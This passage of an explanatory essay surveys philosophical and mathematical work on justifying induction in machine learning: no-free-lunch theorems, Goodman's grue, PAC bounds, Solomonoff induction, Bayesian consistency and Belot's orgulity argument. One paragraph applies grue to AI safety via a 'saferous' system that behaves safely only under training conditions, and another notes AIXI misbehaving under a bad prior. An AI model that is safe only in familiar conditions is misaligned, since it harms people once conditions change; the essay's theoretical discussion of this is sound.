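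Learning theory gives a reason to choose a small class, as Sterkenburg's core argument did, but the learner needs other knowledge to choose between two classes of the same size.

### Hume, Goodman and past success

Hume's argument implies that experience cannot supply this knowledge, even though straight lines and thresholds have worked before. He held that experience cannot justify induction, because to conclude from past success that induction will go on succeeding is itself an induction. He also held that logic alone cannot justify it, because no contradiction arises if unseen cases differ from seen ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the no-free-lunch theorems to this second part of the argument.

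Ebtekar and colleagues use a counting argument to make the point about experience. Suppose a technician has fully mapped nine devices with a hundred inputs each, and all nine had thresholds. The technician can treat each whole device as an input and its complete labelling as the label. The tenth device has 2^100 possible labellings, and the same proof shows that each of these occurs in equally many of the device sequences that fit the first nine.

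Evolution does not remove the need for such an assumption. In a toy model from the same paper, each creature in an infinite population computes a fixed function on the 19 inputs and survives a day only if it gives the right label for that day's input. After three days, all the survivors agree with the three examples. If every function was equally common in the original population, only one survivor in 19 gives the right label on the fourth day, which is the rate for random guessing. The survivors do better only if functions like the true one were already more common in the original population. The paper suggests that this was the case in real populations, because molecules form simple computing mechanisms more easily than complicated ones.

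The philosopher Nelson Goodman also argued in the 1950s that even if we knew past patterns would continue, we would not know which patterns to extend. His example was "grue", a word for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. In the same way, f₂ agrees with f₁ on the three inputs examined so far and differs on the other sixteen. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the puzzle to AI safety by defining "saferous" as safe under conditions that held throughout a system's training and dangerous otherwise. A system trained only on safe responses has also been trained only on saferous ones.

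### Errors on unseen inputs only

No-free-lunch theorems seem to contradict the guarantees of learning theory, which hold for every source of data, partly because the two usually measure error differently. A PAC guarantee limits the risk, which is the error over all inputs, including those in the sample. Wolpert's theorems measure error only on unseen inputs. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) defends this measure as a way to separate recalling examples from generalizing. The choice of measure matters when there are few possible inputs. Fifty random draws from a hundred equally likely inputs leave about sixty of them unseen on average. A learner who memorizes the sample and tosses a coin for the rest has a risk of about 30%, but is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs.

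The expected risk and the expected error on unseen inputs are nearly equal when there are many possible inputs. Forty yes-or-no features, for example, give about a trillion inputs. If all are equally likely, a sample of a million covers so few of them that the two measures differ by less than one millionth. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore look for another explanation of how both kinds of result can be true.

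They explain that a PAC guarantee compares the learner with the best hypothesis in its class, whereas the no-free-lunch average determines how good that hypothesis can be. For any class of 101 hypotheses on these trillion inputs and a sample of a million, choosing the hypothesis with the lowest training error gives an expected risk at most 0.15 percentage points above that of the best hypothesis, and choosing the one with the highest gives an expected risk at most 0.15 points below that of the worst. Averaged over all possible true functions, both choices are wrong half the time. On this average, the best and worst hypotheses must therefore have risks within about 0.15 points of 50%, so the guarantee holds even though the best hypothesis is barely better than guessing.

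The average over all functions still matters when a learner finds a hypothesis with a low training error, as often happens in practice. Suppose each of the hundred inputs in the threshold example got its label from a coin toss. Some threshold would fit fifty different inputs with a probability of about one in 22 trillion, but it would still get half of the other fifty wrong on average. This illustrates Wolpert's point that reasoning alone cannot link a good fit to low error on unseen inputs. The guarantee implies only that such a misleading fit is rare, and good hypotheses may be rarer still, as they were for the company that tested 1,000 prediction rules.

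### Whether all methods are equivalent

Wolpert concluded in the 1990s that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". He applied this even to cross-validation, which trains several methods on part of the data and keeps the one that does best on the rest, while anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. In an example from his 2021 paper, the two procedures choose between a method that predicts the sample's more common label for every unseen input and a method that predicts the less common one. If the true function gives every input the same label, cross-validation always chooses correctly and anti-cross-validation never does. But the two procedures always give opposite answers, so one is right whenever the other is wrong, and their errors balance over all functions. So under some other priors, anti-cross-validation must beat a coin toss and cross-validation must do worse than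 one.

In these theorems, the phrase "on average" hides the assumption that every function gets the same weight. In a 1995 reply that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, Rao and others called this weighting "the definition of a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". If we assume that nothing can be learned, we should expect all methods to do equally badly.

Wolpert answers that the theorems make no such assumption. He regards the equal weights as a mathematical tool for comparing methods, not as a description of the universe or of anyone's ignorance of it. He adds that the non-uniformity of the real world does not by itself favour any particular method, because the world could be non-uniform in a way that suits anti-cross-validation. If we average over all priors instead of all functions, every method again does equally well.

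Wolpert is right that "the world is not random" is too vague to justify a method. But averaging over priors adds little to averaging over functions. By symmetry, mixing all priors equally gives back the uniform prior over functions, so both averages rest on the same assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that Wolpert puts the burden of proof on users of learning methods, when he should have to justify the equal weights himself. They also see no reason to assign probabilities to possible worlds at all.

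They therefore propose a weaker claim that needs no weights. A method is data-only if the data alone determine its conclusion. No data-only method is universal, because each one does badly in some situation where another data-only method does well. For example, if the sample size is at most half the number of possible inputs, every method has an expected risk of at least 1/4 for some true function, while a method that always outputs that function makes no mistakes.

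Some methods can still be better than others. The philosopher Gordon Belot studied methods that predict an endless sequence of zeros and ones. For several standards of success, he proved that for every computable method there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and in some further ones, so no computable method is best by those standards.

### Justification relative to a model

Most methods in use need a prior or a hypothesis class as well as data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call these methods model-dependent, where a "model" is whatever the user supplies to express an inductive bias. They argue that we should require only that such a method do well relative to the model it is given.

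By that standard, methods are clearly not equivalent. Suppose the true threshold is 42, all hundred inputs are equally likely, and 10% of labels are wrong at random. The best threshold has a risk of 10%, and the worst, which labels every input 0, has a risk of about 57%. With 5,000 examples, a learner who chooses the threshold with the lowest training error has an expected risk of at most 12.2%. A learner who chooses the threshold with the highest training error has an expected risk of at least 55%. The second learner would do better in some cases, but with this much data, only if all the thresholds are nearly as bad as a coin toss.

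Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the possible objection that even empirical risk minimization has a bias, because it assumes that the evidence so far is not misleading, but they reply that this bias is already part of the i.i.d. assumption. If fresh examples come from the same source as the sample, low training error is provably a better guide than high training error. They also admit that some methods do not separate neatly into a procedure and a model. The nearest-neighbour method gives a new input the label of the closest input in the sample, so in the threshold example it gives 41 the label of 40 and 43 the label of 44. It has no explicit hypothesis class, and its bias lies in the choice of what counts as close. Large neural networks are another difficult case.

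The model still needs a justification. Hume assumed that all induction rests on one principle, the uniformity of nature. The philosopher Elliott Sober found a logical mistake in this. Every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as every child has a mother but not all children have the same mother. An engineer who models a device with thresholds because it contains a switch that closes at a certain voltage relies on a fact about switches, which is much easier to defend than a claim about nature as a whole.

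But the engineer learned about switches from earlier observations, and drawing conclusions from those took further assumptions. Those assumptions need justifying too, and so on without end. Samir Okasha, another philosopher, finds this regress less troubling than a single enormous assumption that nobody can test. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this solves the problem. They note that the regress soon goes beyond machine learning, and they conclude that justifying a learning method's conclusions outright comes down to the original problem of induction.

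This assessment of the approach seems right. The approach explains why a sensible person prefers empirical risk minimization to its opposite, and it matches how people work, since they rarely start without any knowledge of the problem. But it helps someone choose between the two classes of 361 functions only if they already know something that favours one of them.

### A prior over all programs

Ray Solomonoff proposed a more ambitious answer in 1964. Instead of choosing a model for each problem, the learner uses one prior that covers every pattern a computer could produce. The data form a string of zeros and ones, and the hypotheses are computer programs that print such strings. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The prior probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output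 begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over programs p whose output begins with x.

After seeing x, the learner gives the next bit a probability of M(x1)/M(x) of being 1. Here x1 means x followed by a 1.

Short programs get much more weight than long ones. If the shortest program for f₂ is 30 bits longer than the shortest program for f₁, f₂ gets about a billionth of the weight of f₁. Both functions fit the three examples, so seeing them does not change the ratio, and the learner expects the input 0 to have the label 0.

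This prior comes with a guarantee that holds for every sequence of data. Let the loss on each bit be minus the logarithm, in base 2, of the probability that the learner gave to the bit that occurred. A predictor's total loss on x is then −log of the probability it gave to x as a whole. If a mixture M gives weight w to a predictor ν, then M(x) ≥ w × ν(x), and taking logarithms gives

loss of M ≤ loss of ν + log(1/w).

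The added term limits the regret, which is how much worse the mixture does than its rival. For a rival with weight 2^(−100), the regret never exceeds 100 bits, however long the sequence is. If that rival predicts every bit correctly with certainty, its loss is zero, so the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits. The mixture's loss is at least one bit each time it gives the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 100 times.

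#### The cost of including everything

No program can carry out this method. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 why no computable method can succeed on every computable pattern. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one bit at a time. If the predictor gives a 1 a probability of at most 1/2, the next bit is a 1, and otherwise it is a 0. The predictor never gives the actual bit a probability above 1/2, but a program can generate the sequence, so another computable predictor gets every bit right. This is a no-free-lunch result for sequences that doesn't average over possible worlds.

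Solomonoff's predictor escapes Putnam's argument only because it is not computable. No general procedure can identify the programs that run forever without printing anything more. One can approximate M(x) by running all programs side by side and adding a program's weight once its output begins with x. These estimates can only rise, but a prediction is the ratio of two of them, so it can move up or down, and one never knows how close it is to its final value. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that a user must at some point stop and predict. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

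#### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Defenders of the theory reply that any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translator program of fixed length, so switching languages changes the bounds only by a constant. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the standard view in the field is that the choice of language is largely insignificant, since the field's theorems hold for every general-purpose language.

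However, the constant can be arbitrarily large. A 50-bit translator can change weights by a factor of about a quadrillion. A language in which f₂ is a single short instruction reverses the preference between f₁ and f₂, and three examples are far too few to correct this reversal. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which defends Solomonoff's approach, concedes that for any short string and any finite continuation, some language makes that continuation the prediction. The problem is worse for an agent that uses the prior to choose actions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI, a theoretical agent of this kind, misbehave drastically.

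Attempts to single out a natural language have not succeeded. Requiring the language to have a short translator into some standard language still leaves someone to choose the standard, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes. Mixing the priors from several languages doesn't avoid the choice either, because the mixture is another prior of the same kind, by a proof that *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites.

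Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains the method's success. The regret bound requires only that every rival get some positive weight. He cites a theorem that mixing the hypotheses with any computable positive weights gives the same family of priors, whether or not the weights favour short programs. He also finds little guidance in the advice to approximate Solomonoff's ideal, because every computable method approximates it for some choice of language. That leaves the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks whether so much mathematics was needed to reach it.

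### Simplicity relative to what the learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that no absolute measure of simplicity exists, and propose measuring a program's length relative to the information the learner already holds, which they call the learner's "information vantage point". The learner's computer can consult a store q of everything it has access to. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short download command can produce it for someone with an internet connection, and the title is enough for someone who knows the play by heart. A predictor counts as accessible if a short program can produce it using q. The earlier *Treatise* similarly suggested placing all prior knowledge in front of the data.

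This suggests an answer to the puzzle about 19 inputs. From our starting point, a short program could select f₁ after the first example, but nobody could have selected f₂ in advance without information equivalent to the three examples.

The main theorem compares Solomonoff's predictor, equipped with q, with a rival that runs a program p. On any data x,

regret ≤ (information that p contains about x beyond what is in q) + a constant.

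The information is the number of bits by which the predictor's loss on x would fall if it could consult p as well as q. A rival with next year's sports results in its code would easily beat the predictor, but nobody can write that program now. A second theorem makes this precise by showing that a short program is very unlikely to generate much information about x that q lacks, even if it uses random numbers. Assuming that everything people and machines do is computable, no predictor they could build will do much better.

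The result combines features of both schools. The method is Bayesian, with a prior over programs, but its guarantee holds for any data, without assuming a probability distribution for them. Gerhard Schurz's work on meta-induction, which compares methods only with accessible rivals, inspired the approach.

The guarantee does not answer Hume, because the predictions may still be inaccurate. If the world stops following any pattern, the predictor will fail along with all its accessible rivals. The paper acknowledges this. It also proves that if a computable process generates the data, the expected regret against any rival at all is at most the complexity of that process relative to q, plus a constant. The paper presents this result as weaker, because nothing ensures that the world is simple relative to what we know.

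Some choice of language also remains. A computer with the store q is formally another computer, so the proposal amounts to ordinary Solomonoff induction in a language that reflects what the learner has access to. This is an improvement, since what a learner has access to is a matter of fact. But some basic machine still has to read the store, and the constant in the theorem depends on which machine is used. The suggested remedy is for everyone to agree on a machine that keeps the constants small. Even a small constant matters when the data are short. A learner who guessed at random would lose only about 13 bits on the three labels in the 19-input example, so a constant of 20 bits would make the bound vacuous.

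The theorem also covers only the logarithmic loss, which lets a learner hedge by giving probabilities near 1/2. Risk and training error count mistakes, and the bound fails for mistakes. An adversary who knew the predictor could make every bit the opposite of its best guess, so the predictor would always be wrong, while one of the two simplest rivals, "always 0" or "always 1", would be right at least half the time. The paper points out that such a sequence is unlikely to arise naturally, because constructing it requires computing the incomputable predictor. It conjectures that a modified bound holds for other kinds of loss, but does not prove one.

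## What each view promises as data accumulate

In the threshold example, more data soon identifies the true threshold. If it is 42, only that threshold fits a sample that includes both 41 and 42. When all hundred inputs are equally likely, a sample of 500 has about a 1.3% chance of missing at least one of them, and a sample of 1,000 has a chance of less than 0.01%. Once a sample includes both, every learner discussed so far gives the same answer, including the Bayesian whose prior favoured 41.

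Statisticians call a method consistent if it converges to the right answer as data grow without limit. Both schools have consistency theorems for much harder problems than this one. The schools differ in which truths their theorems cover and in whether the learner can know how fast it will converge.

### Doob's theorem

If the threshold can be any real number between 0 and 100, a typical prior gives each exact value a probability of zero, so the Bayesian definition of consistency uses neighbourhoods. A prior is consistent at a given truth if, when the data come from that truth, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of it, however small, tends to 1 with probability 1 as data accumulate.

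The mathematician Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that Bayesians should expect their priors to be consistent. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the full statement and proof. The examples must be i.i.d. given the truth, and no two candidates may produce data with the same distribution. Under these and some technical conditions, the prior is consistent at every truth in some set to which it assigns probability 1.

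The proof starts from the fact that a Bayesian's current probability for any statement equals the average of the probabilities they expect to have after the next example. Such a sequence of probabilities is called a martingale, and because it stays between 0 and 1, it settles on some value with probability 1. An endless series of examples also reveals how often each outcome occurs, and so which candidate is true. The value must therefore be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Here, "with probability 1" means according to the learner's own prior.

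The condition that candidates produce different data can fail in simple cases. If the input 41 never comes up, thresholds of 41 and 42 produce the same data, so the learner who began 97 times as confident in 41 as in 42 will remain so. The i.i.d. condition matters too. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) extends Doob's theorem to some data that are independent but not identically distributed, and gives an example in which the theorem fails.

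The theorem allows a prior to fail on any set of truths to which the prior gives a probability of zero, and this set can contain nearly every candidate. For example, the theorem holds for someone who starts out certain that the threshold is 41, even though they are consistent only if it is 41. Miller replies that a sensible prior avoids this problem when finitely many numbers are enough to describe each candidate. In that case, if the prior density is positive everywhere, the exceptions have a total length, area or volume of zero. He concedes that the theorem doesn't show whether a particular truth is an exception, and that the exceptions can be very numerous when it takes infinitely many numbers to describe a candidate.

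### When weight near the truth is not enough

The statistician David Freedman studied these exceptions in the 1960s, for repeated independent trials with unknown outcome probabilities. If the number of possible outcomes is finite, as with a die, a prior is consistent at a given truth exactly when it assigns positive probability to every neighbourhood of that truth. A prior that spreads belief over all the possibilities is therefore consistent whichever one is true.

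If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the prior must still give weight to every neighbourhood of the true distribution for the posterior to converge on it, but this is no longer enough. Freedman proved that for any two distributions, some prior gives weight to every neighbourhood of the first, yet its posterior converges on the second when the first is true.

For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and records the number of tosses, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. A learner considers a rival in which the coin lands heads only a third of the time, along with cut-off versions of the truth, in which the number of tosses never exceeds some limit k but otherwise follows the true pattern. The versions with high limits are extremely close to the truth, so every neighbourhood of it has positive prior probability. But an observation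 will eventually exceed any given version's limit and rule that version out.

Now suppose that each version has prior weight proportional to e^(−5^k). After a thousand observations, the largest is usually around 10, so the data rule out versions with limits below about 10. The data typically favour the remaining versions over the rival by a factor of around e^120, but their prior weight is about e^(−10,000,000). More data favour the remaining versions more strongly but also rule out those with the most prior weight. With probability 1, the learner becomes certain of the rival.

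This prior is contrived, but Freedman showed that failure is typical, in the mathematical sense that the exceptions form a meagre set. A set is meagre if it is the union of a finite or infinite list of nowhere dense sets. A set of numbers is nowhere dense if every interval contains a shorter interval with none of the set's members. For example, the fractions between 0 and 1 form a meagre set because they can be listed and each one alone is nowhere dense, even though every interval between 0 and 1 contains some of them. The same definitions work for sets of distributions or priors, with small regions in place of intervals.

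With infinitely many outcomes, the typical prior gives weight to every neighbourhood of every distribution but is consistent only on a meagre set of true distributions. Consistent estimation is still possible whatever the true distribution is, because the observed share of each outcome tends to its probability. Some priors are also consistent for every true distribution, but a user has to choose them deliberately.

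Something can be "typical" in this sense without being probable. For example, the numbers from 0 to 1 can be split into a meagre set and a set with a total length of zero. Inconsistency can nevertheless affect natural priors, as Persi Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1986. They considered repeated measurements of an unknown quantity, with errors from an unknown symmetric distribution. With standard priors for the quantity and for the errors, there are error distributions for which the Bayesian estimate never settles on the true value.

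In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz found a condition that rules out such failures. It uses a stricter measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence of a candidate q from the truth p is

D(p, q) = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x)/q(x)),

summed over all outcomes x. It is the average amount by which one observation favours the truth over the candidate, on a logarithmic scale. For every positive number, however small, the prior must give positive probability to the candidates whose divergence is below it. In the coin example, the rival has a divergence of about 0.12. Every cut-off version has an infinite divergence, because the truth can produce an observation that the version considers impossible. The prior therefore fails the condition.

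Schwartz also assumed that statistical tests can distinguish the truth from the candidates outside a neighbourhood of it, with error rates that shrink to zero. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) describes her theorem as the basis of many modern results on priors over infinitely many dimensions. Unlike Doob's theorem, Schwartz's theorem establishes consistency at every truth that meets its conditions. A user can check these conditions in advance for a range of possible truths, without knowing which is correct.

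### Merging of opinions

Subjective Bayesians often answer the complaint that priors are arbitrary by saying that people with different priors will eventually agree. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known result of this kind in 1962. Suppose Anna gives positive probability to every event that Ben does. Then Ben must be certain that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event will shrink to zero as they see the same data. If Ben also gives positive probability to every event that Anna does, she must be certain of this too. The two threshold learners meet the condition because both give every threshold some probability.

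The condition is stronger than it looks, because it covers statements about the whole infinite sequence. Suppose Ben is sure that a coin is fair, while Anna considers all biases equally likely. Both give positive probability to every finite sequence of tosses. But Ben is certain that the share of heads will tend to exactly 1/2, and Anna gives this probability zero. No number of tosses will change either opinion. If the coin is fair, their forecasts for the next toss will still converge, so this disagreement may not matter in practice.

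The philosophers Clark Glymour and John Earman made the more basic complaint that theorems about convergence and merging describe what Bayesians believe will happen to their opinions, which may not be what actually happens. *Deterministic Convergence and Strong Regularity* starts from this complaint.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) turns this complaint into an argument against Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.) He considers a learner who sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence has some property, such as whether the 1s eventually stop. No finite amount of data can settle this, because the 1s could still either stop or keep appearing forever.

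Suppose a learner gives probability 1/2 to each of two hypotheses about a sequence of 0s and 1s. Under the first, every digit is a fair coin toss, so the 1s go on forever. Under the second, the digits are coin tosses up to some point and zeros from then on, and each later stopping point is half as probable as the one before. This learner will think the 1s have probably stopped whenever the current run of zeros makes up more than half of the data.

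Now suppose the 1s appear only at positions 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on. Just before position 27, the learner is 99.4% sure that the 1s have stopped. Then another 1 appears and the learner abandons this view. Just before position 81, the learner gives odds of about 45 million to one that they have stopped and is wrong again, as it will be before each of the infinitely many later 1s.

Such sequences are typical. However a sequence begins, it can continue with enough zeros that the learner concludes the 1s have stopped, and then with another 1. This can be repeated any number of times, so for every n, the sequences that make the learner switch fewer than n times are nowhere dense. The sequences on which the learner eventually stops switching are a countable union of these sets, so they are meagre.

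Belot proves this for every "open-minded" prior, meaning one for which, whatever the data so far, some further data would raise the probability of the property to at least 1/2 and other further data would lower it below 1/2. But a convergence theorem that is similar to Doob's and does not require i.i.d. data implies that every Bayesian must assign probability zero to failing in this way.

Belot objects that Bayesians may not admit that they might fail. He doesn't blame them for the failure itself, since any other open-minded method also fails on typical sequences. A person could reasonably choose a prior as the best available and still think it might fail on the actual data, but under Bayesianism this combination is incoherent. Changing the prior doesn't help. One can repair a countable list of failures by giving each of those sequences a little probability, but the new prior will fail on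 infinitely many other sequences, and anyone who adopts it must be just as certain of avoiding them.

Belot defends open-minded priors against the objection that rational people should not have them. He gives the example of a moon whose motion is probably chaotic but may be periodic in some very complicated way. An astronomer who repeatedly records its position has no reason to expect that a finite number of records will settle for good whether the motion is periodic.

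### Replies to Belot

Several critics doubt that meagre sets have anything to do with rational belief. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, quotes the philosopher Simon Huttegger, who says that topology (the branch of mathematics that defines meagre sets) deals with closeness, while probability deals with rational belief, so neither restricts the other. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, give a supporting example. It would be absurd to forbid someone from believing that a coin is fair, yet anyone who believes this is certain that the share of heads will tend to 1/2, and the sequences in which it does so form a meagre set.

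Nielsen and Stewart think, however, that this refutes only an exaggerated version of Belot's argument. Belot needs only the premise that a rational person may sometimes take typical failures seriously, not that everyone must. Countably additive Bayesianism is inconsistent with that weaker premise.

Huttegger's other reply concerns the endless sequence. In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, he argues that the worry largely disappears if we consider learning from a finite number of observations, however large. A learner who asks whether a 1 will appear in the next million positions can wait and see. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger 2022) goes further and replaces standard probability theory with a nonstandard version. There, a Bayesian expects to converge only on hypotheses that finite evidence can approximate. This seems a good answer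 for practical purposes, but it amounts to conceding that the standard theorem's conclusion is too strong for the remaining hypotheses.

In *For Bayesians, rational modesty requires imprecision* (2015), Brian Weatherson accepts Belot's argument against Bayesians whose degrees of belief are exact numbers and takes it as a reason to prefer imprecise degrees of belief, represented by a set of probability functions. Each function in the set assigns probability 1 to its own success, but it may assign positive probability to sequences on which another function fails. The set as a whole therefore need not represent certainty of success.

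In *Bayesian Humility*, Adam Elga rejects a different assumption of the convergence theorems, countable additivity. Under this rule, the probability that at least one of several mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities, even when there are infinitely many events. De Finetti rejected the rule because it forbids a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. The tickets' equal probabilities would have to sum to 1, but they sum to infinity if they are positive and to 0 if they are zero. If Bayesians need only obey the rule for finitely many events, they can give positive probability to their own failure to converge.

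Nielsen and Stewart extend this result by proving that one can start with any coherent probabilities for finite stretches of data and add probabilities for endless sequences so that every typical set has probability 1. A person can therefore agree with someone who thinks a coin is fair about the probability of every finite series of tosses, and still expect to fail wherever failure is typical.

Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, argue that this kind of modesty is not worth much. One of their examples is the hypothesis that the share of 1s never settles but swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1. Such sequences are typical. A learner follows another of Nielsen and Stewart's constructions and mixes an ordinary prior, which gives the hypothesis probability 0, with an unusual one that gives it probability 1. If the two have equal weight, the learner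 starts with probability 1/2 for the hypothesis.

The unusual prior assigns probability 1 to each next digit along one particular sequence. As soon as the data depart from that sequence, only the ordinary prior is left, and the learner becomes certain that the hypothesis is false, even if the share of 1s does swing forever. The learner gave this error a probability of 1/2 at the start, but that has no effect on later decisions, because a learner who is certain acts the same way whether or not the certainty is correct. Giving up countable additivity therefore lets Bayesians admit that they may fail, but in this example admitting it does not protect them.

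Zaffora Blando instead asks how many questions the objection affects. She considers learners whose priors give positive probability to every finite string of digits. If a finite amount of data is certain to settle a question, such a learner always converges to the truth. Convergence is still typical if a finite amount of data could prove the answer to be yes, as with "Will a 1 ever appear?", or could prove it to be no. It is also typical if some method of guessing is sure to end up with the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has done so.

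Whether the 1s eventually stop is a more complex question than any of these. Zaffora Blando proves that, at this level of complexity and above, every computable prior of this kind has some question on which success is meagre, whether or not the prior is open-minded in Belot's sense. The objection doesn't apply to a question about the label of the input 42, because a single noise-free example can answer it. The objection is therefore strongest for claims about the whole infinite future, which seldom affect practical predictions.

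### Rates that hold for every distribution

The basic guarantee in statistical learning theory includes a rate of convergence. For any data distribution and any class of hypotheses with finite VC dimension, a suitable method has an expected risk that exceeds the best in the class by at most a constant multiple of 1/√n, where n is the sample size. If some hypothesis in the class has zero risk, the bound improves to a constant multiple of 1/n.

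Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, consider this standard too pessimistic. The worst distribution may change with the sample size, but in practice the source of the data stays the same while the learner collects more. They therefore ask how fast the risk falls for each fixed source, and let the constants in the rate depend on that source.

When a class contains hypotheses whose risk is zero or arbitrarily close to it, there are only three possibilities as the sample size n grows, apart from trivial classes: the risk can fall exponentially, it can fall in proportion to 1/n, or there is no limit on how slowly it may fall.

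| Class | VC dimension | Best rate for each fixed source |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds from 1 to 101 | 1 | Exponential |
| Thresholds at any positive whole number | 1 | Exponential |
| Thresholds at any real number | 1 | 1/n |
| Any labelling of one finite block, 0 elsewhere | Infinite | Exponential |
| All functions on the real numbers | Infinite | Arbitrarily slow |

To compare the first and third rows, suppose the true threshold is 42, all inputs are equally likely, and the learner places its threshold at the smallest input labelled 1. With 100 examples, its expected risk is 0.57% if the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and 0.99% if they are the real numbers from 0 to 100. With 1,000 examples, the figures are 0.00004% and 0.1%. With whole numbers, the learner makes no more errors once it has seen the input 42, but with real numbers a small gap always remains between its threshold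 and the true one.

In the fourth row, the inputs are divided into separate blocks of one input, two inputs, three inputs and so on. Each hypothesis assigns label 1 to some inputs in a single block and label 0 to all other inputs. No sample size is enough for every source, because the relevant block may be far larger than the sample. But for any fixed source, the first example with label 1 identifies the block, leaving only finitely many hypotheses.

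To determine which rate applies, Bousquet and colleagues imagine an opponent who asks for the label of one input after another. The rate is exponential only if the opponent cannot plan endless questions for which every possible sequence of answers fits some hypothesis at each stage. With real-valued thresholds, the opponent can do this by always asking about the middle of the remaining interval. With positive whole numbers, an answer of 1 to the first question leaves only finitely many thresholds, so the plan can fail. A similar game, in which the opponent asks about one input, then two at once, then three, separates the classes with a rate of 1/n from those without any rate.

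For some classes that allow an exponential rate, some versions of empirical risk minimization converge arbitrarily slowly. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, extend the classification to sources that no hypothesis describes perfectly. For finite classes with at least two hypotheses, the gap between the learner's risk and the lowest risk in the class can still fall exponentially. For infinite classes, it can fall almost exponentially, somewhat faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slowly, and the same two games determine which.

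### Convergence without a deadline

A learner can also aim for the best of all possible prediction rules, not just the best in a restricted class. In 1977 Charles Stone proved that some simple methods achieve this in the limit for every distribution, a property learning theorists call universal consistency. One such method gives each new input the most common label among its k nearest neighbours in the sample. Its expected risk tends to the lowest that any rule could achieve if, as the sample grows, k grows without limit but shrinks towards zero as a share of the sample.

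However, nobody can say how long convergence will take. Luc Devroye and others showed that for any method and any rate of convergence, however slow, there is a source on which the method does worse than that rate at infinitely many sample sizes. The reason is similar to the one behind the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose a coin toss determines the label of each whole number, and enough numbers are rare that after a million examples, half of all new inputs are still ones the learner has never seen. The learner can only guess their labels, so its expected risk is at least 25%. Spreading the probability over a larger number of rare inputs can make the risk fall as slowly as one likes.

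Universal consistency is still a stronger guarantee than Doob's theorem, because it has no exceptional set. Doob's theorem leaves out a set of truths with prior probability zero, and Freedman's results show that this set can include almost everything in the topological sense. Bayesians are also equally certain of success on easy and hard problems. As Belot points out, they are as sure of it when they face infinitely many outcomes as when they toss a coin. A learner can tell easy problems from hard ones before seeing any data by working out the VC dimension and the two games.

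A rate that holds for every distribution applies only to a restricted class of hypotheses, and it measures success against the best hypothesis in that class, which may be poor. Without a restricted class, the learning theorist has no rate to offer either, and a doctor who knows only that a method will eventually succeed cannot tell whether several hundred patients are enough. Testing the current rule on fresh examples shows how well it performs so far, but not how much the next million examples would help.

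## What happens when the true function is outside the model

Suppose that in the threshold example, inputs from 43 up have label 1 except for 70, 71 and 72, which have label 0, perhaps because the device has a fault in that range. No threshold describes this rule. If all hundred inputs are equally likely, the best threshold is 43, which mislabels 3% of them.

A Bayesian model is misspecified if it does not contain the distribution that produced the data. A Bayesian who considers only the 101 thresholds and assumes noise-free labels will often be unable to compute a posterior. A sample of fifty includes at least one of the three exceptional inputs 78% of the time, and it almost certainly includes an input from 43 to 69 as well. No threshold fits the labels of both, so every likelihood is zero. P(D) is then also zero, and applying Bayes's rule means dividing zero by zero.

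A Bayesian who assumes that 10% of labels are wrong at random does get a posterior. Among 5,000 examples, the threshold 43 disagrees with about 150, while 42 and 44 each disagree with about 200. Each extra disagreement divides the likelihood by nine, so 43 is about 9^50 times as probable as either neighbour. The Bayesian has found the best threshold, but after seeing the input 70 about fifty times, always with label 0, still gives the next 70 a 90% probability of having label 1. More data won't change this, because the prior gives the true rule no weight. A learner who instead estimates the noise rate from the data settles on 3%, the right overall error rate, and becomes 97% sure that 70 has label 1.

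The agnostic guarantee still holds, because its proof does not assume that some threshold is correct. In at least 95% of samples of 5,000 examples, every threshold's training error is within 0.029 of its risk. A theorist who chooses the threshold 43 after seeing a training error of 3% can therefore conclude that its risk is at most 5.9%. The theorist has not discovered the exception either, but makes no claim about the input 70.

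### The closest distribution in the model

The noisy-label learner settled on the best threshold because of a general fact about misspecified posteriors. Recall that the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p, q) is the average amount by which one observation favours the truth p over a candidate q, on a logarithmic scale. When a learner compares two candidates, each observation multiplies the ratio of their posterior probabilities by q₁(x)/q₂(x). The logarithm of this factor averages D(p, q₂) − D(p, q₁), so after n independent observations the data have multiplied the ratio by roughly

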